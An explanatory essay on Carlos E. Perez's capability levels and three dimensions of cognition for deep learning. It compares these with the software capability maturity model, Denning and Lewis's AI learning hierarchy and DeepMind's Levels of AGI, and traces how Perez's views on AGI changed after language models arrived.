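# Carlos E. Perez's capability levels for deep learning and AI

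## Maturity models and Perez's view of deep learning as intuition

Carlos E. Perez is a software developer who writes about deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the numbers inside a large network of simple units. Writing as Intuition Machine, the name of both a blog and a company, Perez proposed five capability levels for deep learning systems, later overhauled them as a "capability maturity model", and also sorted machine cognition into three dimensions. Perez used these schemes to try to judge how far machines had come toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine intelligence that can take on any kind of task. Definitions of AGI vary, and Perez's own understanding of it changed over time.

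Perez wrote mainly for people who build and buy software. The startup directory Motherbase lists Intuition Machine as a firm of perhaps two people that helps businesses use deep learning. Intuition Machine's *The Deep Learning AI Playbook*, copyright 2017, has the same purpose. It compares deep learning with the early World Wide Web, when for years many people could not see how to make money from the web, and offers managers a framework for finding uses for deep learning. *Artificial Intuition* (2018), which Perez describes as a spin-off of the *Playbook* for a much wider audience, covers many of the same topics, including the three dimensions of cognition.

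Perez now sells *Artificial Intuition* as one of the very few books that predicted generative AI. The sales page mentions two predictions: language models that perform tasks without examples of them, and diffusion models, which generate pictures by learning to turn noise back into images. The table of contents names neither. A section on "Non-Equilibrium Information Dynamics" may cover diffusion models, since the 2015 paper that introduced them borrowed from non-equilibrium thermodynamics. But a heading is weak evidence for a claim of foresight made after generative AI had arrived.

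### A scale for software organisations

A capability maturity model is a staged scale on which each level builds on the one below. The software industry's version began in the 1980s, after several US military projects that relied on software subcontractors ran over budget and finished far behind schedule. The US Air Force funded a study of the causes at the Software Engineering Institute, part of Carnegie Mellon University. Watts Humphrey, who joined the institute in 1986 after a long career at IBM, supplied the central idea that organisations improve in stages, by solving the problems of their working process in a particular order. The institute released an outline and a questionnaire in 1987 and a full model in 1991, which Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) revised in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. In the article *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*, they argued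 that developers' fundamental problem was managing the process of making software. Better tools bring little benefit where projects habitually run late and over budget.

The model has five levels. At the first, "initial", work is ad hoc and success depends on individual heroics. At "repeatable", the organisation documents its work well enough to try the same steps again. At "defined", it has a standard process. At "managed", it measures that process and uses the measurements to guide it, and at "optimizing", it deliberately keeps improving the process. Under the model, an organisation cannot skip a level, since a firm with no standard process has nothing stable to measure.

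The Air Force wanted the scale for choosing contractors, but a scale like this can also guide the organisation it rates. The programmer Martin Fowler, in *Maturity Model* (2014), considers this the real benefit and uses bartenders as an example. At the first level, a bartender can make a dozen basic drinks. At the second, the bartender knows a hundred recipes and can substitute a missing ingredient, and at the third can invent a drink to suit a few loose constraints. A first-level bartender should therefore learn to make substitutions before trying to invent drinks. For Fowler, the useful result of an assessment is a list of what to learn next, and finding the level is a step toward making that list.

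Most of the software people Fowler knows nevertheless disdain maturity models, which Fowler attributes to the software model's history. That model came with a culture of heavy documentation and advance planning, which was opposed by "agile" programmers, who work in short cycles and change plans often. Certification did more damage, because once companies saw that a high rating gave them an edge over competitors, they had a reason to pursue the rating for its own sake, and the resulting certificates were often bogus. Fowler wonders whether the temptation to compare levels will always undo whatever good a maturity model does.

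Critics also pointed out that firms could write successful software without the prescribed processes, and the institute itself called the evidence that higher levels bring better results supportive but not rigorous. An Air Force captain, Tom Schorsch, wrote a parody with levels below the first. When the software tester James Bach attacked the model, Curtis replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that much of the criticism rested on misconceptions, some of which Curtis had shared on first reading Humphrey. Curtis added that the framework made more sense after reflection on what had separated well-run projects from disasters. This is the testimony of a practitioner who helped write the model, and it does not settle whether the levels come in the right order.

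In a comment that Fowler quotes, Jason Yip objects to the order of the levels. He argues that most maturity models run from what is easier to what is harder and present this ranking as the path a learner should follow, when the best path may start with something difficult.

Yip's objection matters a good deal for Perez, who kept the form of the scale but used it to rate machines instead of organisations. A company at the second level can read the description of the third and act on it, but a neural network can't. Researchers might act on it, but they will probably build a different network. Perez's scale is therefore a conjecture about the order in which a whole field will acquire abilities, rather than a plan for self-improvement. Even a perfectly sound ranking of machines by capability would not show that the field will acquire those abilities in the same order.

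### Networks, memory and training

Deep learning covers several designs. In the simplest, the feedforward network, numbers pass from input to output through layers of units, without looping back. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Given the pixels of a photograph, the network might return 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". It keeps no trace of that photograph when it processes the next one.

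Other designs have a memory. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a store of numbers as it goes. Adjustable gates control how much of the store to keep, change or pass on. When reading "the keys that the man left on the table", it can retain the fact that "keys" is plural until it has to choose between "is" and "are". A Neural Turing Machine adds a separate block of memory, which the network learns to write to and read from. It can, for example, store a list of digits and then reproduce them in order.

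Training a network means finding good weights, usually by gradient descent, which measures the error, works out which small change in each weight would reduce it, makes that change, and repeats. For example, a network might multiply its input by a single weight, *w*, and be trained to give the answer 6 for the input 2. At *w* = 1 the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Moving *w* against the slope by one tenth of the slope's size takes it to 2.6 and cuts the error to 0.64, and further steps bring *w* close to 3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. *How we solve problems we don't fully understand*, a page from the University of Illinois, argues that a network whose parameters fit the data is a hopefully useful approximation that supplies no underlying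 understanding of the world.

### Logic and intuition

Perez's February 2017 essay *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI*, which the data-science site KDnuggets republished, starts from dual process theory. This psychological theory holds that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, as when recognising a friend's voice, and the other slow and deliberate, as when working through a tax form. Classical AI, in which programmers wrote rules and the machine drew inferences from them, concentrated on logical thought. Perez places deep learning with the intuitive kind and calls it artificial intuition. Its behaviour looks biological although none of its parts are, and Perez thinks people discovered it largely by luck.

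Perez's later book, *Artificial Intuition*, makes the same comparison using the ideas of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The book's description credits Kahneman with introducing the idea of two kinds of thinking. This is too generous, because other psychologists had worked on dual process theories before Kahneman made the idea famous.

Others besides Perez have compared deep learning to intuition. Fabrizio Falchi, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, cites Kahneman's example of a small child who looks at an animal and says "doggie" without knowing why, and observes that a deep network does much the same. O'Reilly's *Machine Learning for Designers* describes a child who learns how objects move by watching and trying, with no awareness of Newton's equations. In both cases the learner performs well but cannot state a rule, and this is where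 the analogy is strongest. But this similarity in outward behaviour gives no reason to expect that the network works internally as the child does, or that it will develop in the same way.

A KMWorld columnist writes in *Artificial intuition* of having long dismissed the phrase "artificial intuition" because intuition is so often a terrible guide, and of taking it more seriously only as machine learning began to change the columnist's idea of knowledge. People can use slow thought to check their intuitions, but a network that only recognises patterns has no such check. Perez seems to have seen the need for one, since the *Playbook* has a section on coordinating rationality and intuition. The 2017 essay groups consciousness with logic rather than intuition. In it, Perez notes that integrated information theory and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's two-network theory of consciousness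 both include some mechanism for tracking cause and effect, as dual process theory does.

### Anderson's case against reductionist methods

Much of the essay's argument comes from Monica Anderson, an independent AI researcher in Silicon Valley whom Perez credits with seeing early that the classical route to AGI was all but broken. *Monica Anderson Biography* dates the start of Anderson's research to early 2001 and lists a blog on artificial intuition from 2007, well before deep learning became prominent. Anderson paid for most of the work from private income, protects it as a trade secret and has no academic publications.

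Anderson's target is reductionism, the practice of reducing a messy problem to a simple model and then working on the model. In *Experimental Epistemology*, Anderson argues that somebody has to decide what is relevant and discard the rest before science can begin, and that science has no equations for how to do this. A programmer who gives a machine a finished model has therefore already done the part that required intelligence. AI research should aim at machines that perform this reduction themselves.

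In Anderson's argument, as Perez's essay reports it, reductionist methods have seven properties. An investigator using them seeks the best possible answer (optimality) and all the answers (completeness), and gets the same result each time (repeatability) within a bounded time (timeliness). The investigator also prefers the simplest theory that explains the data (parsimony) and can understand both how the result came about (transparency) and the result itself (scrutability). Anderson conjectures that intuition cannot arise from such methods and proposes "model-free" ones, whose parts are individually unintelligent. Anyone who builds an intelligent system out of intelligent parts is, in Anderson's words, "just pushing the problems down one level". Anderson keeps the details private, so Perez can only speculate about the parts. He lists sixteen candidates, including trial and error, table lookup,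 mindless copying, remembering failures, evolution and markets.

The point about unintelligent parts is a good one, because an explanation of intelligence that still contains an intelligent component is incomplete. The seven marks are less useful for separating deep learning from what came before. A deep network does lack transparency, and often scrutability. But gradient descent searches for the lowest error, which is a fairly traditional kind of optimisation. A feedforward network answers after a fixed number of steps, and with its weights fixed it ordinarily gives the same output for the same input. Perez also ends by likening the search for simple mechanisms to parsimony, which is one of the seven marks.

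Andrews (2023) gives another reason to doubt the term "model-free". *The Devil in the Data* disputes the view, held by some philosophers of science, that machine learning differs from classical modelling because it does without theory. Andrews argues that scientists who use machine learning necessarily bring theory to the work. Andrews was not replying to Anderson. Still, Anderson wants the machine to select what is relevant, and the choices people make about training data and what counts as an error look very much like that selection.

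Perez also cannot use Anderson's own system as evidence for deep learning, because it replaces gradient descent with a process of variation and selection, and Anderson contrasts it with popular language models at nearly every point. Anderson reports that the system, running on a laptop, learns enough English syntax in under five minutes to score 100% on a classification test that Anderson devised and calls simple but fair. It does not hold a conversation. According to Perez, Anderson does accept deep learning as an alternative approach to artificial intuition. Perez therefore takes from Anderson the general thesis that intelligent behaviour can emerge from simple parts, and evidence that deep learning supports this thesis has to come from deep learning's own results.

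### Local rules and a global signal

Perez amends the thesis in one respect. In the KDnuggets essay, Perez prefers the term "localized models" to "model-free" because each part should act only on information from its immediate surroundings, while the behaviour of the whole emerges from many such interactions. Conway's Game of Life is the illustration. On a grid of square cells, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No cell has any information about the wider grid, yet some patterns, known as spaceships, travel across it indefinitely.

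Gradient descent does not fit this description, as Perez admits. In a network of many layers, an early weight affects the error only through the weights that come after it, so training has to carry information about the error backwards through the whole network, which is called backpropagation. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, with an input of 1, a desired output of 6 and *a* = 1. If *b* is 2, the output is 2, which is too low, and *a* should rise. If *b* is −2, the output is −2, which is also too low, but *a* should fall. The unit that holds *a* receives the same input in both cases, so the direction in which *a* should change can't be determined without information about *b* and the final error.

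This is awkward for Perez, because the essay calls deep learning the only artificial intuition shown to work very well, yet deep learning breaks the rule that successful systems are supposed to follow. Perez expected "modular" deep learning, which assembles systems out of separate networks, to relax the requirement for backpropagation. The large language models that came afterwards still learned by backpropagation, so purely local learning has remained a preference, which Perez called a personal bias. A weaker claim still holds for trained networks, which produce capable behaviour even though each unit computes its output only from its own inputs.

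Perez also draws a lesson about forecasting from the Game of Life. Anyone can follow a spaceship cell by cell, but mathematicians have no general method for predicting what an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually do. The essay overstates this when it says that nobody understands why so simple a system behaves as it does. Perez thinks AI research is in a similar position. In 2017, deep learning still lacked several abilities, such as transferring learning from one task to another, and Perez thought these might emerge from existing mechanisms or might need new ones that somebody would find by chance. On this view, AGI could be one accidental discovery away, which fits poorly with a maturity model, where each level is supposed to prepare for the next.

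## The five capability levels and their overhaul

Perez published two versions of the capability levels, first in *Five Capability Levels of Deep Learning Intelligence* and then in *A New Capability Maturity Model for Deep Learning*, which replaced it. He opens the second by describing the earlier scheme as a map made "a couple years ago" that needed a drastic overhaul. The replacement was out by 18 February 2019, when the website Experfy published his essay *The 5 Kinds of Problems where Deep Learning is Applicable* (2019), which links to it. That dates the original to about 2016 or 2017.

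In Perez's original model, level one is the feedforward network and level two adds memory, so at this step, at least, he ranks networks by their parts. His definitions of levels three to five, and of the levels in the new model, were not available.

### What memory adds

Suppose a network has to report whether a lamp is on. The lamp starts off, and each press of a button switches it on or off. Every second the network receives a 1 if someone pressed the button and a 0 if nobody did. A feedforward network with three inputs receives only the last three values. After the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 the lamp is on, and after 0, 0, 0, 0 it is off, but in both cases the network's input is 0, 0, 0. It gives the same answer both times, so one answer is wrong, and training can't fix this. A fourth input would separate these two sequences, but the same problem would return with sequences of five.

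A network with memory can solve the problem by storing one number, *s*, which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. When a new input *x* arrives, the network adds *s* and *x* to get a total *t* and replaces *s* with max(0, *t*) − 2 × max(0, *t* − 1). If *t* is 0 the result is 0, if *t* is 1 it is 1, and if *t* is 2 it is 2 − 2 = 0. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored number becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 1, and the lamp is on after three presses. The formula is a small feedforward network with two units. The only addition is that its output comes back as an input one second later.

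Memory counts as a higher level because a network with memory can do everything a feedforward network can, by ignoring the memory, and can also keep track of the lamp over a sequence of any length. The difference is smaller in practice than in principle, since a wide enough feedforward network can handle any sequence whose maximum length is known beforehand. Having memory also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to use it well. Another Experfy article describes one that did, the differentiable neural computer, which learned to use an external memory to answer questions designed to imitate reasoning in ordinary language.

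It is harder to say what a third step of this kind would add. Perez says in the KDnuggets essay that universal computation, the ability to run any program, needs only computation, signalling and memory. A Neural Turing Machine with enough memory already has all three. Higher levels therefore can't extend what a network could compute in principle, so they must concern what it can learn to compute.

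### The abilities missing in 2017

Perez's 2017 list of what deep learning lacked is about learning in this sense. Domain adaptation means coping with a change in the kind of data, as when a network trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. Transfer learning means using what was learned on one task to learn another. Continuous learning means taking in new material over time without losing the old, and multitask learning means learning several tasks with one network. Perez added that researchers had no solid grasp of unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. His claim that deep learning lacked transfer learning was harsh even for 2017, when image recognition researchers routinely adapted a network trained on one large collection of photographs to another task.

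Each of these abilities describes how learning in one situation carries over to another. Unlike a memory, none of them is a part that an engineer can add. A single new mechanism might therefore supply all of them, or each might need its own. Perez did not claim to know which, and he noted that engineering had far outpaced theory.

By 2019 Perez was more definite. In the Experfy essay, he puts deep learning "at Level Two" of the new model and says that AGI will require cognitive capabilities that nobody has yet invented. He also dismisses unsupervised learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn) as ways of solving AI, although a poor grasp of unsupervised learning had been one of the gaps two years earlier. He argues that evolution arrives at cognition through "stepping stone skills", which depend on the problem to be solved. This is a reason to expect progress in stages, but also to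 doubt that one series of stages will be enough, because a system for controlling a vehicle and a system for designing buildings would start from different skills and might need different series.

### Forecasting when progress comes by accident

If the next advance may come by accident, as Perez thought in 2017, his levels can't be used to predict when it will happen. Maturity models for organisations sometimes include time estimates, which Fowler's *Maturity Model* traces to experience with earlier clients. A consultant who has taken seven clients from level two to level three, in three to seven months each, can give the eighth a rough idea of how long the move will take, though Fowler says such estimates are as crude as the model they belong to. Perez had no earlier cases to average, because the field of AI makes each move only once.

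A forecast of the order is more defensible. If an ability depends on memory, even someone who discovers it by luck will be working with a system that has memory. The forecast is only as good as the claim of dependence. The lamp example supports that claim for one step, and every other step would need a separate argument.

Even when one level really depends on another, the field may reach both at the same time. In Conway's Game of Life, the glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid, and the glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders. The gun can't exist without the glider. People found the glider first, but anyone who had found the gun first would have discovered both at once. A chance discovery in deep learning could likewise take the field up two levels together, and someone waiting for the lower level as a warning would get no warning.

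### Ranking machines by what they can learn

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis proposed another hierarchy in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, published in *American Scientist* in 2019. They wanted to help people judge when to trust AI systems, using a classification that did not depend on any definition of intelligence. In their hierarchy, machines at a lower level cannot learn some functions that machines at a higher level can. They later revised it in *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

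| Level | 2019 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Basic automation |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Rule-based systems |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Generative AI |
| 5 | Creative AI | Reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | Human-machine interaction |
| 7 | (none) | Aspirational AI |

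A thermostat is at level 0 because its feedback never changes what it does. The chess computer Deep Blue is at level 1, and a network that learns to name faces from labelled photographs is at level 2. In both versions, the example of level 3 is AutoClass, a program that sorted 5,425 infrared observations into classes it wasn't given. All but one of the classes matched the astronomers' own, and the astronomers took the exception as a discovery.

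The 2019 version also puts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at level 3, on the grounds that it learned by playing against itself without examples of human games. Its successors did learn that way, but the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from records of human games, through supervised learning, and chose its moves partly with a search procedure written by programmers. It thus combined methods from three levels. A letter to the magazine, *Hierarchy of Learning* (2020), raises a similar difficulty about level 4. A machine at any lower level could also take input from many agents, so it is unclear why interaction among agents should have its own level. The revision no longer gives it one.

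The rule itself is also flawed, because it can rank two machines above each other. In the *Communications of the ACM* article, one machine is more powerful than another if, in a reasonable time, it can learn some tasks that the other cannot. AlphaZero, the level 5 example, taught itself chess and Go, and can learn to play Go to a standard that a basic language model, at level 4, does not reach. But the language model can learn to write a letter and AlphaZero can't, so each outranks the other. A ranking also requires that the higher machine can learn everything the lower one can. Perez's step from level 1 to level 2 meets that requirement, but several of Denning and Lewis's steps do not.

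Denning and Lewis conclude from the hierarchy that no machine so far has any intelligence and that human intelligence may not be computable. The hierarchy can't support this. In 2019 they reported no working machines at its two highest levels, but that only shows what people had built by then. Showing that something is not computable requires a proof that no program could do it, and neither article offers one.

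### Ranking by performance

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI classifies systems by capability rather than mechanism. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, examine nine existing definitions of AGI and draw six principles from them. Under the first, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", a system need not think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI. The framework rates systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well.

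A level 1 ("emerging") system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A level 2 ("competent") system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a level 3 ("expert") system reaches the 90th percentile. The comparison is with people who have the skill, so a system's written English is judged only against that of fluent, literate adults. Level 4 requires the 99th percentile, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone, according to *The Five Levels of AGI* from the podcast SuperDataScience. Each level has a narrow and a general form, and the general form requires meeting that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. AlphaGo is a narrow level 4 system. In his 2019 essay, Perez places both AlphaGo and software that makes scanned books searchable within reach of deep learning at Level Two.

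In DeepMind's scale, Morris and colleagues use mechanism to decide what counts as AI, then rank AI systems by performance. Level 0, "No AI", includes the calculator, although it beats everyone at long division and would be a narrow level 5 system if only performance counted. Level 0 also includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, because people do the work.

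### When several abilities arrive together

The transformer, the design behind large language models, is hard to place in any of the three schemes. It takes in a long stretch of text at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give the others. Transformers trained to predict the next word turned out to be able to translate, summarise and write programs.

The transformer's position on Perez's original ladder is ambiguous. A single pass through a transformer is feedforward, which suggests level one. But when it generates text, each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as a memory. A transformer tracking the lamp could write "on, on, off, on" and would then need only its last word and the next press of the button. Whether it belongs at level one or level two depends on whether the text counts as part of the system. Neither level reflects how many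 jobs one design can do.

Denning and Lewis responded to generative AI by adding a level to their hierarchy. This follows from their view that "learning power comes from structure", but it means that the hierarchy changes whenever somebody invents an important structure, so it can't have predicted the invention. ChatGPT also doesn't fit neatly in the new level, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is one level higher, for the final adjustments, according to the *Communications of the ACM* article.

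DeepMind's scheme needs no new level for a design that improves on many tasks at once. Such a design would score higher, and might skip a level. Morris and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that the ability to learn new skills could speed up progress to the next level. In September 2023 they judged that the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them level 1 general systems. The drawback of a single rating is that it covers very uneven abilities, so the researchers recommend that developers publish each system's mix of levels.

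The OECD uses separate scales for nine domains, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision, instead of a single number. A new system can therefore move up on some scales and stay where it was on others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) keeps one overall standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like DeepMind's standard, it measures capability. These schemes can accommodate unexpected advances because they assume very little about which abilities depend on others, but for the same reason they give little guidance about which ability will come next.

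### What can be said for ranking by architecture

Knowing a network's design can establish a limit before any test. The design shows that the three-input network will fail on the lamp however much data it gets, while a poor test score would not show whether more training might help. Knowing the design also matters when a system passes. A table listing the right answer for every sequence of up to ten presses would get a perfect score on a test that stopped at ten, and only someone who knew it was a table would expect it to fail at eleven.

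Denning and Lewis's concern with trust is another reason to examine how a system works internally. In the *American Scientist* article, they describe a network that reads road signs and mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign after someone puts a few pieces of masking tape on it. That network would score well on a test with ordinary signs. Someone who knows that it learned by fitting examples would know that it needs separate checks on unfamiliar inputs.

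These are good reasons to study architecture but weaker reasons to rank systems by it. Arguments from design work best for showing what a system cannot do, but a scale of progress has to record what systems can do, including abilities their developers did not anticipate. DeepMind's rule is better for that purpose. Morris and colleagues leave room for measures of process, which they think may become possible with advances in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Such measures would describe what a network had learned to do internally, whereas Perez's first two levels describe only the parts it had before training.

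## Three dimensions of cognition and the arrival of language models

Perez's capability levels place each system on a single scale, but he also divided machine intelligence into three dimensions: autonomous, computational and social. A system can be advanced in one dimension and have no ability in another. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around an unfamiliar flat but can't follow a spoken request has some autonomous intelligence and almost no social intelligence.

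Intuition Machine's 2017 *Playbook* already had a section on the dimensions, immediately after one headed "Near Term Predictions", so Perez had them at about the same time as the ladder rather than as a later replacement for it. He overhauled the levels afterwards.

### Gardner's objections

In March 2019 the psychologist Howard Gardner summarised and criticised the scheme in *Comment on "Three Cognitive Dimensions for Tracking Deep Learning Progress"*. In his theory, which dates from around 1980, people have several intelligences instead of one. He pictured each as a computing device for a particular kind of information, such as language, music or facts about other people. Perez had sorted eight of these intelligences into the three dimensions.

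| Dimension | What it covers | Human intelligences Perez assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Adaptation, as in living organisms | Bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic, rhythmic-musical, interpersonal |
| Computational | Decision-making, as in computers and people | Spatial, logical |
| Social | Language, conventions and culture | Verbal, intrapersonal |

Perez surprisingly places interpersonal intelligence, the understanding of other people, under autonomous, and intrapersonal intelligence, the understanding of oneself, under social. He may have thought that people read each other's moods by instinct and learn to describe themselves through language, but this is a guess. Gardner objects to the placement of language and music, which he would have put under computational. He pictures every intelligence as a computing device, so he could have put all eight there, and he and Perez probably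 meant different things by "computational".

Gardner's more serious objection is that the scheme may confuse what a system does with how it does it. He likens the autonomous dimension to learning by neural networks and the computational one to the manipulation of symbols. But a neural network can make decisions, and a system can adapt without one. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both decide on chess moves, though Deep Blue followed programmed rules and AlphaZero relies heavily on a neural network. A spam filter that only counts words adapts to new kinds of junk mail. Gardner acknowledges that he may be missing something, and asks how anyone can tell which form of intelligence a system is using.

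Language models make that question harder to avoid. A chatbot judged by what it does is social when it holds a conversation and computational when it writes a program. If it is judged by how it works, Gardner's comparison makes it autonomous because it is a neural network, although it usually runs only when someone types a request. The scheme makes more sense if the dimensions describe only tasks. Gardner comes close to this reading when he praises the attempt to account for three things that people and machines must do: carry out their own operations, evolve under physical and biological pressures, and deal flexibly with others.

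### From self-awareness to agency

Gardner also reports that Perez described AGI as "self-aware sentient automation", meaning a machine that knows it exists and can feel. Perez later took a different view in Thoughtforms Life's *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin. Levin's framework treats minds of all kinds as points on a continuum. The recording is undated, but Levin mentions people's alarm at suddenly meeting a linguistic intelligence, which suggests they spoke after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

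In this conversation, Perez says that psychologists modelled general intelligence on human beings, who have agency, and therefore can't conceive of it without agency. He says there is now something that appears to be generally intelligent but is "completely devoid of agency". Under the 2019 description, a machine without self-awareness could not have been AGI. Perez had moved closer to Morris and colleagues, who count a system as AGI if it is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The two statements aren't exactly comparable, because self-awareness, feeling and agency are separate properties, and the earlier statement is Gardner's paraphrase. Still, language models seem to have led Perez to separate problem-solving from the other properties of a human mind.

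Levin had rejected the all-or-nothing view of agency shortly before Perez made this remark. Perez had asked whether a system trained in conditions where it had to survive would become an AGI with agency. Levin answered that current systems have "extremely low agency" and that engineers could build systems with more. He later said that the useful questions are what kind of agency a thing has and how much. He suggested the "cognitive light cone" as one measure, meaning the extent in space and time of the largest goals a system can pursue.

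Levin's main argument is that every adult was once a single cell, and that physics didn't turn into mind at any moment in between. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but something that grows gradually can still start from zero. Children, for example, learn to read gradually but can't read at all when they are born. Perez could therefore accept Levin's scale and put language models at the bottom of it.

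They may also disagree about what agency is. An AI agent that spends hours repairing a program is pursuing a larger goal than a thermostat does, so its light cone is larger. But its user chose the goal, so if agency means having goals of one's own, a longer task does not give the system more agency.

Levin's biological examples help explain what he thinks machines lack. An early duck embryo is a disc of perhaps 50,000 cells. As a graduate student, Levin scratched such discs with a needle, which split the cells into islands, and each island organised itself into a separate embryo. The genes had not fixed the number of individuals in advance, and the cells determined where each one ended. In robotics and AI, designers usually draw that boundary. Levin adds that every layer of a living thing solves problems, unlike the parts of a robot. For example, if an experimenter shifts a tadpole's mouth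 to one side, the tissues move it back as the animal develops.

This fits awkwardly with the thesis Perez took from Anderson that intelligence has to come from unintelligent parts. The two ideas are compatible only if the competent layers eventually rest on incompetent ones, as cells rest on chemistry. In Thoughtforms Life, Perez contrasts living matter with deep learning, which he calls "just calculus and linear algebra". The contrast is a weak argument because, as Levin points out a little later, a single-celled paramecium is just chemistry in the same sense.

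A system with little agency can also be dangerous. When Perez raises the fear that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, Levin mentions leaded petrol, which did widespread harm without having any intentions. He thinks people could put software in charge of important things and it could then fail in ways they had not anticipated.

### GPT-4 on Perez's scale

Perez was interested in machine self-awareness well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intuition* has a section called "Machine Self-Awareness", followed by "The Strange Loop", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's phrase for systems that refer back to themselves. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, Perez could try asking a machine about itself.

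That June, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Carlos Perez on A Pattern Language for Generative AI*, Perez described giving GPT-4 an old blog post of his that mapped about six levels of AI capability and asking which level it had reached. GPT-4 placed itself around the middle, with little capacity for counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened if something had been different). Perez had expected that answer and took it as a sign that GPT-4 could examine its own abilities to some degree.

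GPT-4's training text contained plenty of writing about language models, so a simpler explanation is that it could have matched that writing against the post. Asking it to rate another well-documented system would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If it rated that system equally well, introspection would not be needed to explain its answer about itself.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because Perez at least compared GPT-4's account of its abilities with its performance. He asked GPT-4 for techniques that people could use in writing prompts, ten at a time, and got about 70 before it began to repeat itself. Some of the examples looked impossible to him, but they worked when he tried them. However, a model that can follow many instructions will succeed at many of those it makes up, whether or not it has any self-knowledge. A stronger test would also include asking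 GPT-4 to name tasks it would fail at.

Perez was still using a scale of levels in 2023, and he applied it to GPT-4 without changing the levels. He had put deep learning at Level Two in 2019, so if this was the same scale, he rated GPT-4 a level or two higher.

### Fluency, empathy and a date for AGI

According to BRIK64's *What Artificial Intuition Gets Right — And What It Can't Verify* (2026), Perez's later theory of cognition extends dual process theory by classifying thought as fluent or empathic as well as fast or slow. This gives four modes: fast and fluent (pattern recognition), slow and fluent (mathematical reasoning), fast and empathic (reading a social situation), and slow and empathic (moral deliberation). BRIK64 sells software verification and uses the theory to promote its product, so its account needs some caution.

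BRIK64 says Perez holds that language models work almost entirely on the fluent side and lack empathy, meaning the ability to model what goes on inside other agents. It then concludes that language models don't reason. That doesn't follow, because the fluent side includes mathematical reasoning, at which the best models now excel.

If this account is right, Perez, who once placed verbal intelligence in the social dimension, now counts the production of text as fluency and limits the social dimension to understanding others. This brings him somewhat closer to Gardner's view that language is computational. It also suits language models, because their ability to write a letter of condolence can be classed as fluency without settling whether they understand grief.

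BRIK64 also describes a proposal by Perez for checking what AI produces, now that it produces code and text faster than people can review them. The AI's intuition would guide the search for an answer, and the AI would then translate the answer into formal mathematics for verification. BRIK64 objects that one AI would merely be agreeing with another. The objection is wrong about the final check, because a proof checker is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. The translation is more vulnerable to error. If somebody wants a program that sorts a list, but the formal version requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

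Perez (2025), in *The Survival Guide for The AI Singularity*, turns from machines to what people should do about them. The book's published summary describes AGI as an intelligence that improves itself recursively and dates its arrival to "by 2026", a date it attributes to the people building it. Perez had thought in 2017 that AGI might be one accident away, and in 2019 that it needed abilities nobody had invented. The summary supports the new urgency with the statement that AI capability doubles every three to six months, which is a fourfold to sixteenfold increase in a year, but it is unclear what is doubling. It couldn't be a position on a ladder of capability levels, because a ladder ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are.

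The *Survival Guide* uses levels to rank people rather than AI systems. Its four levels of "human-AI synthesis" run from "Tool User", whom AI can replace, to "Consciousness Shepherd", whom it supposedly can't. Another scale, for institutions, descends from "Innocent Metrics" to "Catastrophic Failure" as organisations pursue their measures at the expense of their purpose. Fowler described much the same problem in companies that chased maturity ratings, and AI developers could repeat it by training systems to score well on a capability scale.

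Perez continued to rank things in stages, but after 2022 he changed his mind about what general intelligence requires, the view behind his capability levels. Neither the interview nor the summary of the *Survival Guide* gives a revised set of levels for AI systems, and the distinction between fluency and empathy is between kinds of thought.

### Did Perez predict generative AI?

On the sales page for *Artificial Intuition*, Perez supports the claim to have predicted generative AI by saying that in 2017 he "wrote about" diffusion models and "zero-shot" language models, which need no examples of a task. Diffusion models already existed by then, and in 2016 Google had shown zero-shot translation between pairs of languages for which its system had no paired examples. A book could have discussed both without predicting that either would lead to ChatGPT or to software that generates images on request.

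His other writing from the period counts against a strong version of the claim. In the 2019 Experfy essay, Perez dismissed unsupervised learning as a way of solving AI, but language models acquire most of their abilities through a form of it, by predicting unlabelled text. Four days before the essay appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translation and summarising without being trained for either. A 2017 passage saying that a model trained to predict text would take on tasks nobody had trained it for would be strong evidence of foresight, but the sales page quotes none.

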